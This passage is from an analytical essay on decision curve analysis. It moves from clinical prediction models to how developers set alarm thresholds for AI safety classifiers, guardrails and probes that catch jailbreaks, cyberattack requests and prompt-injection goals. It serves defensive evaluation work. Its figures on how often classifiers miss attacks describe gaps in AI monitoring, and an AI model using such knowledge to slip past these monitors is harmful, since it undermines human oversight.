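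Rothblum and Yona tested a related rule, based on the average rather than the maximum error, on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. A model fitted to all patients was poorly calibrated for those who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds it did worse for them than a default strategy. Allowing for an average error of 20 percentage points effectively removed this harm, but largely because the rule ignores the model at extreme thresholds. With an allowance that large, the rule means treating nearly everyone if the intended threshold is below about 17% and no one if it is above about 83%. With plenty of training data, the same allowance removed much of the model's benefit. The method is therefore a sensible precaution in a new setting, but it is a poor substitute for collecting outcomes there.

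### When the disease is rarer in practice

Predictions can also be inaccurate because a disease is more common in the study than in practice, as in the sepsis study, where prevalence was 33.8%. This difference in prevalence changes the predicted risks and the numbers of true and false positives, but not the threshold.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, adjust for both. They first multiply each patient's predicted odds of disease by the ratio of the prevalence odds in practice to those in the study. If sepsis affects 10% of emergency patients, a predicted risk of 40% in the study becomes about 13%. They then reweight the patients so that sepsis is as common in the sample as in the emergency department. Each patient with sepsis counts as 0.10/0.338, or about 0.3 of a patient, and each patient without it as 0.90/0.662, or about 1.4. They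 use the new predictions and weights to estimate net benefit in practice.

The prevalence is often uncertain. If it could be anything from 5% to 15% in this example, the same patient's risk could be anything from about 6% to 19%, and a doctor with a threshold of 10% would not know whether to treat. Flores and colleagues ask experts for a lower and an upper bound on the prevalence and average the net benefit between them. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in log-odds, because prevalence can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. A decision curve varies the harm-benefit ratio and holds the prevalence fixed, while this score does the reverse. A score can vary both at once, but the formulas become hard to compute and interpret.

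The adjustment is correct only if patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it. This assumption is plausible when a disease causes the symptoms and only its frequency differs. It fails if the study recruited severe cases from intensive care and the emergency department sees early ones. It also fails for many forecasts of future events. For example, a town may have more heart attacks because its residents are older. A good model already accounts for age, so multiplying their odds by a prevalence ratio would count age twice.

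### Patients with different stakes

Older patients often have more to lose from surgery, so their thresholds are higher. But reading an older patient's net benefit from the right of the curve and a younger patient's from the left can mislead, as Kerr and colleagues show with invented data. In their example, two models have almost identical curves in the whole population, which consists of two groups with thresholds of 40% and 60%.

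| Net benefit | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| First group only, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Whole population, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Second group only, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.191 |

Model I is clearly better for the first group and Model II for the second, but the decision curves for the whole population don't show this. The two groups have the same spread of predicted risks under Model I but different spreads under Model II. Plotting a separate decision curve for each group solves the problem and requires enough patients in each group, but no new theory.

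Kerr and colleagues go further and advise individuals against using a decision curve with their own thresholds, because net benefit is a property of a population. In their 2010 paper on regret, Tsalatsanis and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They say that when no strategy is best over the whole range, the doctor should elicit a threshold in the clinic and look up which strategy is best at that threshold. Which advice is right depends on why the threshold is unusual. Men who simply dread needles may have the same distribution of risk as other men, in which case the general curve applies to them. But if a man's threshold is high because he is 80, he belongs to a group with different risks and needs that group's curve.

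### Severe and mild cases

Patients within one group can also differ in how much they gain from treatment. Suppose there are 100 cancers, 20 of them aggressive, and two models with the same number of false positives. The first model finds all 80 slow-growing cancers and 10 aggressive ones, while the second finds 65 slow-growing cancers and all 20 aggressive ones. The first has the higher net benefit because it finds 90 cancers rather than 85. But if finding an aggressive cancer is worth five times as much as finding a slow-growing one, the weighted totals are 130 and 165, and the second model is better.

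One solution is to divide the outcome into categories and give each its own threshold. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) does this for patients with acute diarrhoea in Bangladesh, using models that estimate the probabilities of no, some and severe dehydration. It uses thresholds of 5% to 15% for severe dehydration, which requires hospital admission and intravenous fluids and is dangerous to miss. For any dehydration, it uses 60% to 80%, because missing a mild case does little harm and unnecessary treatment uses up scarce resources. No single ratio could represent both, because the thresholds imply that missing severe dehydration is 5.7 to 19 times as harmful as treating it unnecessarily, while missing any dehydration is only 0.25 to 0.67 times as harmful.

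The models beat the World Health Organization's rules and both default strategies in each range, so two ordinary decision curves were enough to justify choosing the models. If one model had been better for severe dehydration and another for any dehydration, the analysts would have needed to combine the curves. To do this, Quintana and colleagues propose dividing the net benefit for each outcome by that outcome's prevalence, so that the maximum is 1. They then average over the range of thresholds and take a weighted average of the outcomes, giving severe dehydration about twice the weight of any dehydration. On this measure, their model for children under five achieved 38% to 52% of the maximum, depending on the distribution of thresholds they assumed.

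Dividing by prevalence changes what the weights mean, which makes them harder to interpret. If 10% of patients are severely dehydrated and 60% have some degree of dehydration, a true positive on the severe curve adds six times as much to its standardised score as one on the other curve. Doubling the weight for severe cases raises this to 12 times, which is probably not what a clinician means by calling them "twice as important". An interviewer would have to ask how many cases of one outcome are worth one case of the other and convert the answer into a weight. The interviewer would also need a range of thresholds for each outcome.

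Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, instead give every case its own cost. They add up the costs of the cases a classifier gets wrong and divide by the total cost of all cases. If all costs are equal, the result is the ordinary error rate. For a collection of 1.8 million online comments, they derive the cost of misjudging a comment from the votes of the people who labelled it as toxic or harmless:

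Cost = | ln((votes for toxic + 1) / (votes for harmless + 1)) |

Misjudging a comment that ten people unanimously call toxic has a weight of 2.4, about seven times the weight of 0.34 for a comment that splits them six to four. A simple classifier based on word frequencies misjudged 5.3% of comments, but these made up only 1.8% of the total weight, so most of its mistakes were on comments people disagreed about. A fine-tuned language model had a lower error rate, 4.7%, but the same weighted error of 1.8%. It did better mostly by getting more of the debatable comments right.

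These costs measure how clear a case is, which can differ from how much harm an error does. Ten people may agree that a mild insult is toxic but disagree about a veiled threat, and the vote formula would then give the insult the higher cost. The formula also gives a false alarm and a miss the same cost if the votes are equally lopsided, so it needs a separate cost ratio between the two. In Kang and Mussmann's medical example, the cost of misclassifying high blood pressure is the distance from the cut-off of 130 mmHg. That is closer to a measure of harm, but it assumes that misclassifying a reading of 150 is twice as serious as misclassifying one of 140. When the stakes are known in money, as with Elkan's fraudulent purchases, it is straightforward to give each case its own cost and threshold. Using the costs to train classifiers did not improve them consistently, so for now the costs are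 mainly used in evaluation.

### Regret and intuition

Net benefit comes from expected utility theory, which people's choices often violate. People may avoid an action because they would find it hard to forgive themselves if it went wrong. Tsalatsanis and colleagues therefore reformulated decision curve analysis in terms of regret. If one missed case counts as one unit of regret, the reduction in regret from using a model instead of treating no one equals the model's net benefit.

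Regret theory in this form therefore changes how an interviewer asks about the two errors but not how an analyst compares models. The comparison stays the same because this form treats regret as proportional to lost utility. It could change if one enormous regret felt worse than many small ones with the same total.

The dual-process model, which combines intuition with calculation, makes a bigger change. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give intuition a weight γ between 0 and 1. Intuition responds to felt harm and felt benefit, which are the regret of treating unnecessarily and of failing to treat. Deliberation uses the calculated H and B. Their threshold can be written as

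pt = H/(H + B) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (felt harm − felt benefit)/H]

with a maximum of 1. If γ is zero, this is the ordinary threshold. With H = 1, B = 9 and γ = 0.5, a doctor whose felt harm is 2 and felt benefit is 1 has a threshold of 15% instead of 10%. Reversing the two feelings gives 5%. The model can therefore explain why two doctors who have read the same trials treat different patients, and it predicted physicians' choices fairly well in the experiment on embolism and leukaemia.

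It is much less convincing as a guide to what doctors should do. If a doctor's feelings match the calculation perfectly, with a felt harm of 1 and a felt benefit of 9, one would expect the threshold to remain 10%, but the formula gives −30%, which means treating everybody. This happens because the intuitive part gives each kind of regret a weight of one half, however likely the disease is. At γ = 1, the probability of disease no longer affects the decision, so no test or prediction model could be useful. The threshold also depends on the units used to measure feelings. Doubling both felt harm and felt benefit moves it further from 10%, whereas doubling H and B in the ordinary formula changes nothing. Tsalatsanis and colleagues concede that many of the quantities are hard to elicit.

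Some apparent violations of expected utility may occur only because the analyst left out something people care about. Tsalatsanis and colleagues calculate thresholds for prostate cancer from deaths alone, using a survival gain of up to 10 percentage points from surgery and a surgical death rate of 0.4%. These thresholds would justify a biopsy at the slightest suspicion of cancer, which they say no physician or patient would accept. For surgery without a biopsy, the threshold H/(H + B) is 0.4/10.4, or about 4%. But surgery also causes erectile dysfunction in 37% of men. If a patient considers this one twentieth as bad as death, H rises to 0.4 + 37/20 = 2.25 and the threshold rises to about 18%, without any appeal to intuition. Djulbegovic and colleagues generalize this correction by multiplying the harm of treatment by the value a patient places on it relative to the harm of the disease.

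### How certain must the result be?

Net benefit is estimated from a sample, so a model may look better than the default strategies by chance. Statisticians usually respond by calculating a confidence interval and waiting for more data if the difference is not significant. In a 2023 paper, also with the main title *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster, Wynants and Steyerberg argued against this. Their example is a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus arrives on time on 70% of days and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because the journey can't be postponed to collect more data.

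A doctor with a patient in the room is in the same position. Vickers and colleagues imagine validating a model on 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.1674 for the model and 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to 9 fewer unnecessary biopsies per 100 men with no more missed cancers, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.058). A study would need to be four or five times as large to have a reasonable chance of a significant result at this threshold and about 20 times as large at 7.5%, while even 250,000 men would be too few at 5%.

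The p-value makes the evidence look weaker than it is. If nothing was known beforehand and the sampling error is roughly normal, the model has about a 97% probability, based on these figures, of being better than biopsying everyone at the 10% threshold. While doctors wait, they also give up an expected benefit equivalent to 1,000 true positives for every 100,000 men who have a biopsy.

Uncertainty does matter when deciding whether to do more research. The expected value of perfect information is the net benefit expected from choosing a strategy after learning the truth, minus the net benefit expected from choosing now. In the example it is only about 0.00006, or 6 true positives per 100,000 men, because the model is unlikely to be worse and, if it is, would probably be only slightly worse. A further study at this threshold would have to be cheap to be worthwhile. When the interval includes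 substantial harm, Vickers and colleagues would still use the model for now but would want another validation study.

Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, calculate such quantities by updating prior distributions for the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity with the validation data, then drawing many plausible sets of values. Each set gives a net benefit for every strategy. The share of draws in which the model beats both defaults is the probability that it is useful, and the share in which it beats all competitors is the probability that it is best. The method also gives sensible intervals where data are sparse. In a sample of 500 heart attack patients, 36 of whom had the event, the conventional interval shrank to zero width near the highest predicted risks, as if the net benefit there were known exactly. The Bayesian interval stayed wide, although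 it depended increasingly on the prior.

The two papers differ on what to do with a probability of, say, 80%. Cruz and Korthauer leave room for risk-averse readers to keep the current standard of care until the evidence is stronger, because replacing it too early may cause losses that nobody can recover. Vickers and colleagues would switch at any probability as long as the expected net benefit is higher. Their argument is sound if the net benefit includes everything that matters, but it usually omits the cost of retraining staff or reversing a bad decision. An analyst can subtract those costs. If they are small and the hospital can easily switch back, it should follow the best estimate. If a switch would be permanent, or would make it impossible to collect better data, waiting has a value that the ordinary formula omits, but neither case calls for a significance test at 5%.

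### When to do a full decision analysis

Many of these problems can be fixed within decision curve analysis, for example by recalibrating the model or drawing separate curves. These remedies work as long as the decision is between acting and not acting, and a true positive is worth about the same in every case. If high predicted risks mostly come from advanced tumours, which surgery helps only half as much, a true positive at a risk of 80% is worth about half as much as one at 10%. A model that is good at finding advanced tumours will then look more useful than it is. A full decision analysis can assign a different benefit of surgery to each tumour stage. It is also the better tool if doctors can test, wait and treat later, or if an authority has to weigh health against money.

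The other reason is the need for one official threshold. For this, Wynants and colleagues recommend a health economic analysis after researchers have validated the model. Evaluating a model over a range of thresholds is enough to show that it is worth using, but a guideline panel that recommends treatment at a 10% risk rather than 5% has to justify that choice using the outcomes and costs of treatment.

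Such an analysis needs far more data than a decision curve, and many of its inputs will be uncertain. Analysts therefore work out how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. Vickers and colleagues describe an analysis of steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. The best estimate was that 22% of the women given steroids would need intensive care, and steroids remained the better choice unless the true figure was at least 32%. Doctors who disagree with the conclusion can then argue about whether 32% is plausible for their own patients, who may be older, for instance.

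## How are alarm thresholds for AI safety classifiers set now?

Developers of AI safety classifiers, which many papers call guardrails, have no agreed method for choosing a threshold. In documents from 2025 and 2026, some maximise a statistical measure, while others limit the share of harmless requests they block or simply decide how cautious to be. Each of these choices implies a judgement about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, but developers rarely state that judgement.

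### Statistical criteria

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, then tried to prove mathematically that the classifiers would flag anything resembling known toxic examples. Such a guarantee depends on the threshold, so they report results for two, and the one they call optimal maximises the Youden index. As in medicine, this choice implies a harm-benefit ratio set by how rare toxic texts are, not by how much harm they do.

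The "pessimistic" threshold is low enough for the classifier to catch every toxic example in the evaluation data. Insisting on this means accepting any number of false alarms to avoid one more miss, which treats a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm. In practice, the toxic example with the lowest score determines the threshold, so one mislabelled sentence could change it a lot. A classifier that catches all of 100 toxic examples could also still miss about 3% of similar texts in use.

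For the classifier based on the language model BERT, the pessimistic threshold raised the share of toxic content covered by a probabilistic guarantee from 55% to 100%. But a classifier that flagged everything would also reach 100%, because the guarantee doesn't account for false alarms. Both thresholds come from the classifiers' scores alone, not from anyone's opinion of the harms.

Several benchmarks compare guardrails by their F1 score:

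F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Although the two errors have the same weight in this formula, F1 treats them as equally bad only for a perfect classifier. The denominator is the number of flagged requests plus the number of harmful ones. Flagging one more request that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current score, so the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

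If the classifier's maximum F1 is 0.9, this rule sets the threshold at 45%, which implies that a miss is 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If the maximum is 0.5, the threshold is 25% and a miss is implied to be 3 times as bad. The implied ratio therefore rises as the classifier gets weaker, even though a miss does the same harm. For a developer who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would give the right threshold only if the classifier's maximum F1 were 0.002.

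Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced with NVIDIA, uses average F1 on three public datasets as its headline measure. F1 depends on the prevalence of harmful prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest, two of the three datasets. A guardrail that caught 90% of harmful prompts and allowed 95% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the same guardrail's F1 would be about 0.03.

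Artificial Analysis also shows both error rates separately, because the right balance depends on how much each error harms the product. It advises consumer chat services to favour letting safe content through, and clinical or child safety tools to favour catching harm. It doesn't say how strong that preference should be, so the developer of a child safety tool still has to decide whether catching one more harmful item is worth 5 false alarms or 500.

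*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers models' reasoning as well as their answers, likewise describes F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, prefer a weighted F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless content, weighted by how common each is. They argue that harmless requests are more common in practice and that blocking too many of them makes a product less usable. But if one request in 1,000 were harmful, a guardrail that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 above 0.99. In 1884, Gilbert made the same objection to the way Finley's tornado forecasts were scored.

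Some developers use a classifier's default threshold instead of choosing their own. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, using its built-in answers of "safe" or "unsafe". The guardrail caught 85% of the violations in one test set and blocked 9% of the harmless cases. A developer who uses it this way accepts whatever balance between missed violations and false alarms its training produced.

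### A budget for false positives

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an explicit rule for setting thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical weapons. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for longer conversations, and the total rate for single questions could not exceed 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, they could add at most 5 percentage points.

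An earlier prototype, which put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractical. They describe a rate of 1.74% for an improved version as acceptable. The chemical weapons classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They say they keep false positives low to avoid frustrating legitimate users.

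A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 0.38% rate had limited the system's viability. They calibrated several new classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, the four systems they compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of requests, and the final version refused 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

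The refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers considered acceptable fell from 1.74% to 0.05% because better classifiers had made lower rates possible. No one had found that blocking a harmless request did 35 times as much harm as they had thought. A limit of this kind reflects what users will tolerate and what the technology can do, and the number of harmful requests the classifier misses follows from the limit rather than being chosen.

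A fixed refusal budget has the same weakness as the emergency physicians' 1% limit on missed heart attacks, because people who weigh misses against false alarms very differently can agree on it. Suppose that raising the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would let a classifier catch 95% of attacks instead of 90%. In a million conversations, this would block about 1,000 more harmless ones. If 1,000 of the million were attacks, the change would stop 50 more of them, with 20 extra false alarms for each. If only 10 were attacks, there would be 2,000 extra false alarms for each additional attack stopped. Someone who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should accept the higher rate in the first case and reject it in the second, but a fixed budget sets the same rate in both.

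An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the increase for a chemistry student is probably larger than 0.38%.

Cunningham and colleagues used a different rule where a false alarm matters less. In one of their systems, a classifier that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. They set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. This agrees with the formula H/(H + B), which gives a lower threshold here because a second look uses some computing time but does not bother the user, so H is much smaller than for a refusal.

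### Weights on the two errors

Google DeepMind has published error weights that are closer to a cost ratio. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 5 for the share of attacks missed, 2 for the share of harmless security questions flagged, and 50 for the share of ordinary requests flagged.

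They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary requests but can accept an occasional false alarm on a security question. They add that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning attacks. The data used to choose thresholds contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the probes' final scores but not their thresholds.

Weights of 50 and 5 look as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to rates, not to individual cases. One missed attack adds 5 divided by the number of attacks to the total, and one false alarm adds 50 divided by the number of ordinary requests. Therefore,

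Cost ratio = (5 / 50) × (ordinary requests / attacks)

The weights determine how many false alarms a miss counts for only once someone estimates how common attacks are, and that estimate could easily matter more than the weights. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms, and the threshold is about 1%. If one in 100,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

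Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. This produced few false alarms but extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. The table shows results for the probe they selected for further experiments. Its cost ratios assume one attack per 1,000 requests.

| | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
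| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Implied cost ratio | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

With one attack per 1,000 requests, the change in weights led to about 60 more false alarms for each additional short attack caught. That trade is worthwhile if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only 20 times as bad. By preferring the new results, the researchers in effect revealed something about the ratio they would accept, as doctors do when they decide about patients in vignettes. However, they were the only respondents, and they judged error rates on test data rather than consequences for users or victims.

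The 0.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% because the ordinary short requests in Google DeepMind's test were all about coding, which is easier to confuse with a cyberattack than most conversations are.

### A margin of caution

Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model it released in June 2026. At launch, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the earlier refusal rates either, since one session can include many requests.

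Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company expected false positives to frustrate users but accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. In July, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses in four categories, from prohibited to benign. It blocks a large fraction of requests in the "low-risk dual use" category, which it does not consider highly concerning, so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

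According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". In decision curve analysis terms, this is close to acting on everyone. If one biology query in 100,000 were dangerous, blocking them all would be better than allowing them all only if a miss were more than 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

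That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because a blocked query goes to a less capable model. A student with a harmless question still gets an answer, so H is only the difference in quality between the two answers. B is smaller too, since the weaker model gives an attacker some help, though Anthropic says it cannot assist a malicious user as much. The alternative Anthropic describes was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, not to block or allow everything.

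In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow, which reduced the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes. The consultation was about which requests the classifier should block, which determines what counts as a true positive but not how many false alarms one miss is worth.

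According to the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks, although its safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The threshold formula supports this reasoning, since a more capable model can do more damage and stopping an attack then brings a larger benefit. But the reasoning justifies only the direction of the change. The card gives no number that a security expert could dispute if they thought the margin was twice as wide as it should be.

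### Why developers seldom state a ratio

Machine-learning researchers can publish an evaluation of a classifier without considering a cost ratio. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2024 and found that 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported the AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers reported the Brier score, which averages over thresholds.

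Measuring performance by accuracy sets the cost ratio at 1 to 1, while the AUC doesn't fix a ratio. Flores and colleagues build on a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that for calibrated scores the AUC is equivalent to an average of regret over many thresholds, weighted according to the model's own scores. A model that gives most requests a score near 1% is therefore judged mainly at cost ratios near 99 to 1, and a model with higher scores is judged at lower ratios. Flores and colleagues object that a model learns to estimate outcomes, not how bad they are. They recommend asking experts for plausible bounds on the cost ratio instead. Their survey covered binary classifiers of all kinds, so the percentages for safety classifiers alone could differ.

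A brief search of recent preprints found no published study that had elicited a cost ratio for an AI safety classifier, though it could have missed one. The closest result was *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which uses a table of unequal costs to decide when a guard should refer an AI agent's action to a human. In a test with 125 actions, many of them ambiguous, referring almost every action had the lowest expected cost, because the guard could avoid all misses only with a false alarm rate of about 100%.

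But human reviewers get tired. When the researchers accounted for this, the safest policy was to refer fewer actions, and the best number depended on how many the reviewers could handle. When reviewers tire, the harm of one more false alarm depends on how many there already are, whereas the net benefit formula gives every false alarm the same weight.

The paper also compares three reviewer personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance. Their labels for the 125 actions agreed only moderately (an agreement score of 0.52), and the cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed least (0.42). If people disagree this much about which actions are dangerous, two of them could give the same harm-benefit ratio but count different actions as misses.

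## How could a cost ratio for an AI safety classifier be elicited credibly?

Before asking anyone for a cost ratio, a developer can calculate which ratios would justify using a particular classifier. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested the guardrail Llama Guard 3 on 60 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as sending an email or transferring money. The guardrail flagged 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is a violation and that the guardrail performs as well in use as in this test.

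### Which ratios would justify the guardrail?

Among 100 million requests, 1,000 would be violations and 99,999,000 would be harmless. The calculation has four steps:

1. Llama Guard catches 850 violations and misses 150.
2. It blocks 9% of the harmless requests, or 8,999,910, and allows the other 90,999,090.
3. Compared with blocking nothing, it catches 850 more violations and adds 8,999,910 false blocks, or about 10,600 for each catch.
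4. Compared with blocking everything, it spares 90,999,090 harmless requests and adds 150 misses, so it spares about 607,000 requests for each miss.

The guardrail is better than blocking nothing only if one catch is worth more than about 10,600 false blocks, and better than blocking everything only if one catch is worth less than about 607,000.

If one request in 1,000 is a violation, the same 1,000 violations occur among 1 million requests. The guardrail then blocks 89,910 harmless requests and allows 909,090. Dividing these counts by 850 and 150, respectively, again gives limits of about 106 and 6,060.

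The table shows net benefit at both prevalences, in caught violations per 1,000 violations. Blocking nothing always scores zero.

| Cost ratio | Llama Guard, 1 in 1,000 | Block everything, 1 in 1,000 | Llama Guard, 1 in 100,000 | Block everything, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | −49 | −8,990 | −89,149 | −998,990 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 760 | 1 | −8,150 | −98,999 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 841 | 900 | −50 | −9,000 |
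| 100,000 to 1 | 849 | 990 | 760 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 850 | 999 | 841 | 900 |

The upper limit is about 57 times the lower one at either prevalence, because that factor depends only on the two error rates. Making violations 100 times rarer multiplies both limits by about 100, so the two ranges don't overlap, and no cost ratio justifies the guardrail at both prevalences. A developer whose cost ratio is 5,000 to 1 should use the guardrail if one request in 1,000 is a violation, but should block nothing if only one in 100,000 is. An elicited ratio is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know the prevalence to within a factor of 100.

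The ratio matters less if the classifier is better. One of Anthropic's 2026 systems refused about one request in 2,000. Assuming one violation per 100,000 requests, a guardrail with that false-block rate that still caught 85% of violations would be the best strategy at any ratio from about 59 to 666,000. Experts whose ratios differed by a factor of 1,000 could still agree to use it.

Llama Guard's range is uncertain, since 60 actions are too few to measure either error rate precisely. Llama Guard also did worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads, where it flagged 54% of the 35 attack goals and 10% of the 97 legitimate tasks. If one request in 100,000 is a violation, these rates narrow the range to between 18,500 and 196,000. Llama Guard's designers built it to detect harmful content, and that ability transfers only partly to judging an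 agent's actions.

### Clinical lessons that carry over

Developers, like clinical investigators, should name the action before they ask for a threshold, because a guardrail can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model or refer it to a human. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, assign separate costs to a miss, a false alarm and a human review. They then calculate the highest price at which reviews are worthwhile:

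Break-even cost of a review = (cost of errors without reviews − cost of errors that remain with reviews) / share of cases reviewed

The same three costs determine when to review a request and when to refuse it. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit, a miss costs 1,000, a review costs 0.1 and reviewers never make mistakes. Without reviewers, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% probability of being a violation. With reviewers, the developer should review requests with a probability between 0.01% and 90%, and refuse those above 90% without a review. Someone asked for a threshold could therefore answer 0.01%, 0.1% or 90% without changing their views about harm, depending on which decision they had in mind.

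Singh and colleagues add the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes to the cost of each review. If reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, the developer in the example should review requests between about 0.016% and 1.7% and refuse those above 1.7%. The interviewer therefore has to specify how reliable the reviewers are and what a review costs.

A second lesson is to ask for counts rather than percentages, because few people would guess how many errors a percentage implies. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) studies the automated screening of air passengers' booking data for terrorists and serious criminals. It cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still flag 500,000 innocent people a year in the European Union.

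Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, using counts of true and false alarms. On average, respondents accepted false positive rates of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. If a rate of 0.1% means 500,000 false alarms a year, 14.7% would mean more than 73 million. A wrongly flagged passenger faced the same consequences in both settings, so respondents may have considered an attack on a plane worse than one on a ship, or they may be more used to airport screening. Like the limits that Dutch GPs gave for chest pain, these rates aren't cost ratios.

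Developers should also use at least two elicitation methods with the same people and report the gap between the answers. In tuberculosis, thresholds ranged from 2% to more than 50% depending on the method, and there is no evidence that AI developers or security experts would be more consistent. The gap matters if the answers lead to different decisions. With one violation per 100,000 requests, ratios of 20,000 and 200,000 both favour using Llama Guard, but ratios of 2,000 and 20,000 lead to different decisions.

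Finally, the developer should fix the range of ratios before seeing the classifier's results, as in a clinical study. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) supports this precaution. It used one set of data to choose rules for referring support tickets to humans and another to test them. The savings mostly held when the costs were varied afterwards, but one result reversed slightly, and the paper recommends settling such choices before the test.

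### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Most of the ratios elicited in clinics lie between 1 to 1 and 100 to 1. The main exception is the 4,250 false positives that London patients accepted to detect one more bowel cancer, which was the highest number they were offered. If one request in 100,000 is a violation, even the lower limit for Llama Guard is more than twice 4,250. People have little sense of the difference between 10,000 and 100,000 false blocks, and no study has shown that their answers mean much at this scale.

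Converting false blocks into lost time, a more familiar unit, might help. If each one wastes two minutes of a user's time, 10,600 of them waste about 350 hours, and 607,000 waste about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. A respondent can then consider whether stopping one violation is worth 350 hours of other people's time. This assumes that many small annoyances can add up to one serious harm. Some respondents will reject that assumption when the harm is a death, just as some patients refused to accept a missed cancer however many false positives it would avoid.

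Clinicians can also base their answers on experience. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will not recover after a first episode of psychosis. The researchers asked specialist psychiatrists for the relevant range of thresholds. Psychiatrists see what happens to patients whether or not they recover. The urologist who set a range for prostate biopsies could cite what his colleagues already decline to do. A developer who allows a dangerous request rarely learns what the user did with the answer. Developers also have no settled practice to copy, and nobody has data on how often such requests lead to a catastrophe.

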